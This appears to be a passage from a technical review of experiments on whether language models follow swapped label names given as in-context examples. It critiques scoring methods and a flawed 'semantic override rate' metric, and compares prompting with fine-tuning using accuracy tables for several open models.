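Much of the contrast comes from the scoring. Krishna Kumar compared the answers with the original labels, while a fine-tuned model with remapped labels is marked correct when it gives the new label. The table shows the same SST-2 answers scored both ways. With two classes and no unrecognized answers, the two scores add up to 100.

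| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct examples | 92.1 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Exchanged examples, scored against the original labels | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Exchanged examples, scored against the new labels | 13.4 | 23.6 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Drop, using the original labels | 5.5 | 15.9 | 23.9 | 45.1 |
| Drop, using the new labels | 78.7 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 39.9 |

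When answers are scored against the original labels, the drop grows from 5.5 to 45.1 points. It shrinks from 78.7 to 39.9 points when they are scored against the new labels, in the same direction as the fine-tuned curve. The model is following the examples more often, which is counted as wrong under the original labels and correct under the new ones.

A rough calculation gives the share of answers that follow the new labels. Suppose a model judges a fraction *a* of the texts correctly, and its judgment doesn't depend on the labels in the prompt. If it follows the new labels in a share *w* of its answers, its accuracy against the original labels is

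*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight examples, *a* is 0.925 and the accuracy is 0.474, so *w* is about 53 percent. The same calculation gives about 84 percent for text-davinci-002, which was given four times as many examples and tested on different tasks. Here are the results for all eight of Krishna Kumar's models on SST-2 with eight examples.

| Model | Correct examples | Exchanged examples, original scoring | Estimated share following the new labels |
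|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 37.4 | 65 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5 | 47.4 | 53 percent |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 48 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 90.7 | 55.8 | 43 percent |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8 | 60.9 | 37 percent |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1 | 63.0 | 35 percent |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2 | 66.9 | 25 percent |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7 | 81.6 | 11 percent |

Instruction tuning may matter more than model size, which does not explain the order because the largest model is near the middle. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B lost more accuracy than the Instruct version on four of the five two-class tasks, in line with what Wei and colleagues found for PaLM.

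### A measure that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar's main evidence that models cannot learn the exchange is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. It is the share of answers that match both the true label and the exchanged label:

P(answer = *y* and answer = σ(*y*))

Here *y* is the true label and σ(*y*) is the label that the examples would give the same text. The exchange always changes the label, so no answer can match both. For a positive review, the answer would have to be both "POS" and "NEG". A model of any size would therefore score zero, whether it followed the exchanged labels perfectly or ignored them.

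The model's accuracy with exchanged examples needs to be compared with its accuracy with correct ones. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, exchanging the label in a single example made almost no difference to Llama 3.2 3B. Its accuracy against the original labels was 33.5 percent with an exchanged example and 33.6 percent with a correct one. The model gave the exchanged label 66.5 percent of the time after seeing an exchanged example, but this is not strong evidence that it followed the example, because its accuracy was nearly the same with a correct one.

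Tasks with more than two classes make it easier to tell learning from confusion, because a wrong answer can match neither the original label nor the new one. On AG News with eight exchanged examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the original label 43.9 percent of the time, the new label 20.8 percent, and neither 35.3 percent. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong names, 18.7 percent of all answers would have matched the new label. The observed rate is only slightly higher, so the examples seem to have disrupted the model's answers far more than they taught it the new names.

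The instructions also favored the original labels. Every SST-2 prompt asked the model to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", even when the examples swapped the two labels. A model that called a positive review "POS" was therefore following the instructions. The results show that models of this size do not reliably adopt swapped labels after eight examples, though on several tasks their predictions shifted toward them.

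### When the examples change the answer words

A model may also score badly because the examples in the prompt change which words it uses. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models of up to 8 billion parameters on lines that pair a description with a label, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". The models chose "dog" over "cat" for at most 12 percent of the descriptions of dogs when all eight examples were labeled "cat", and for 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced.

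In another test, Liu labeled the examples at random with five short strings, including "foo", "vex" and "orb". Four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on these strings and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". Counting only "dog" as correct would show almost complete failure, even if the models could still tell a dog from a cat. Liu concluded that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers.

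The low probability of "dog" is weaker evidence than it seems. In a related test with four animals and no examples, models also gave the correct name a probability of at most 0.2 percent, because nothing told them to answer with an animal's name. Yet when Liu compared only the four names, the models chose the right one 80 to 95 percent of the time. The nonsense labels may just have failed to raise the probability of "dog".

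A model can still work out a name that is missing from the examples if the name fits with the others, although it gives that name a lower probability. When the examples included cats, birds and fish but no dogs, Llama 3.2 1B gave "dog" an average probability of 34.5 percent for descriptions of dogs, and Qwen3 8B gave it 40.9 percent. With dogs among the examples, the figures were 56.3 and 82.0 percent.

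The effect is large enough to distort tests with very few examples. If two classes are equally common, two randomly chosen examples have the same label half the time. Four examples all have the same label one time in eight, and eight do so one time in 128. Part of any change between one and eight examples could therefore occur because longer prompts contain both names more often. Exchanging names in a fine-tuning set with examples of every class avoids this problem, because the set contains the same names before and after.

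The order of the examples also affects a model's answers. Liu found that one correctly labeled example raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent when it came just before the question, even after seven misleading ones, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that models gave more weight to later examples when the labels changed partway through a prompt. A prompted test should therefore vary the order of the examples as well as their labels.

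### Beyond eight examples

Some models seem to need more than eight examples to learn exchanged labels. *Seeing the Unseen* tested Mistral 7B Instruct on telling illegal promotions from harmless posts, using the original labels "benign" and "illicit", the same two labels exchanged, and abstract labels such as "A" and "B". With fewer than 16 examples, the original labels worked best. From 32 examples on, the exchanged and abstract labels did about as well or slightly better.

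Accuracy with the exchanged names could catch up only if the researchers scored answers against the new labels, so the direction of this curve can be compared with that of the fine-tuned one. Krishna Kumar tested a later version of the same model but stopped at eight examples. The tasks differ, so Mistral might not recover at the same point on film reviews. Still, a failure at eight examples is weak evidence that a model can never learn the exchange from a prompt.

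With 13 classes, the original names gave much higher accuracy than abstract ones at every number of examples, perhaps partly because a prompt of the same length contained fewer examples of each class. The researchers describe these patterns without giving the accuracies, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments, which used examples with exchanged label names, tested a model larger than 12 billion parameters. The evidence for large models comes mainly from PaLM and text-davinci-002, which are several generations old. Berdichevsky and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B more recently, but they explained the exchange in the prompt and gave no examples. These studies do not establish how readily the strongest current models follow exchanged names.

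Extra examples may also help less in a prompt than in fine-tuning. Bornschein and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 difficult tasks with ordinary labels. Increasing the number of available examples from 30 to about 150 raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model from 27.3 to 50.7 percent. When prompted, the same model improved only from 37.2 to 37.6 percent.
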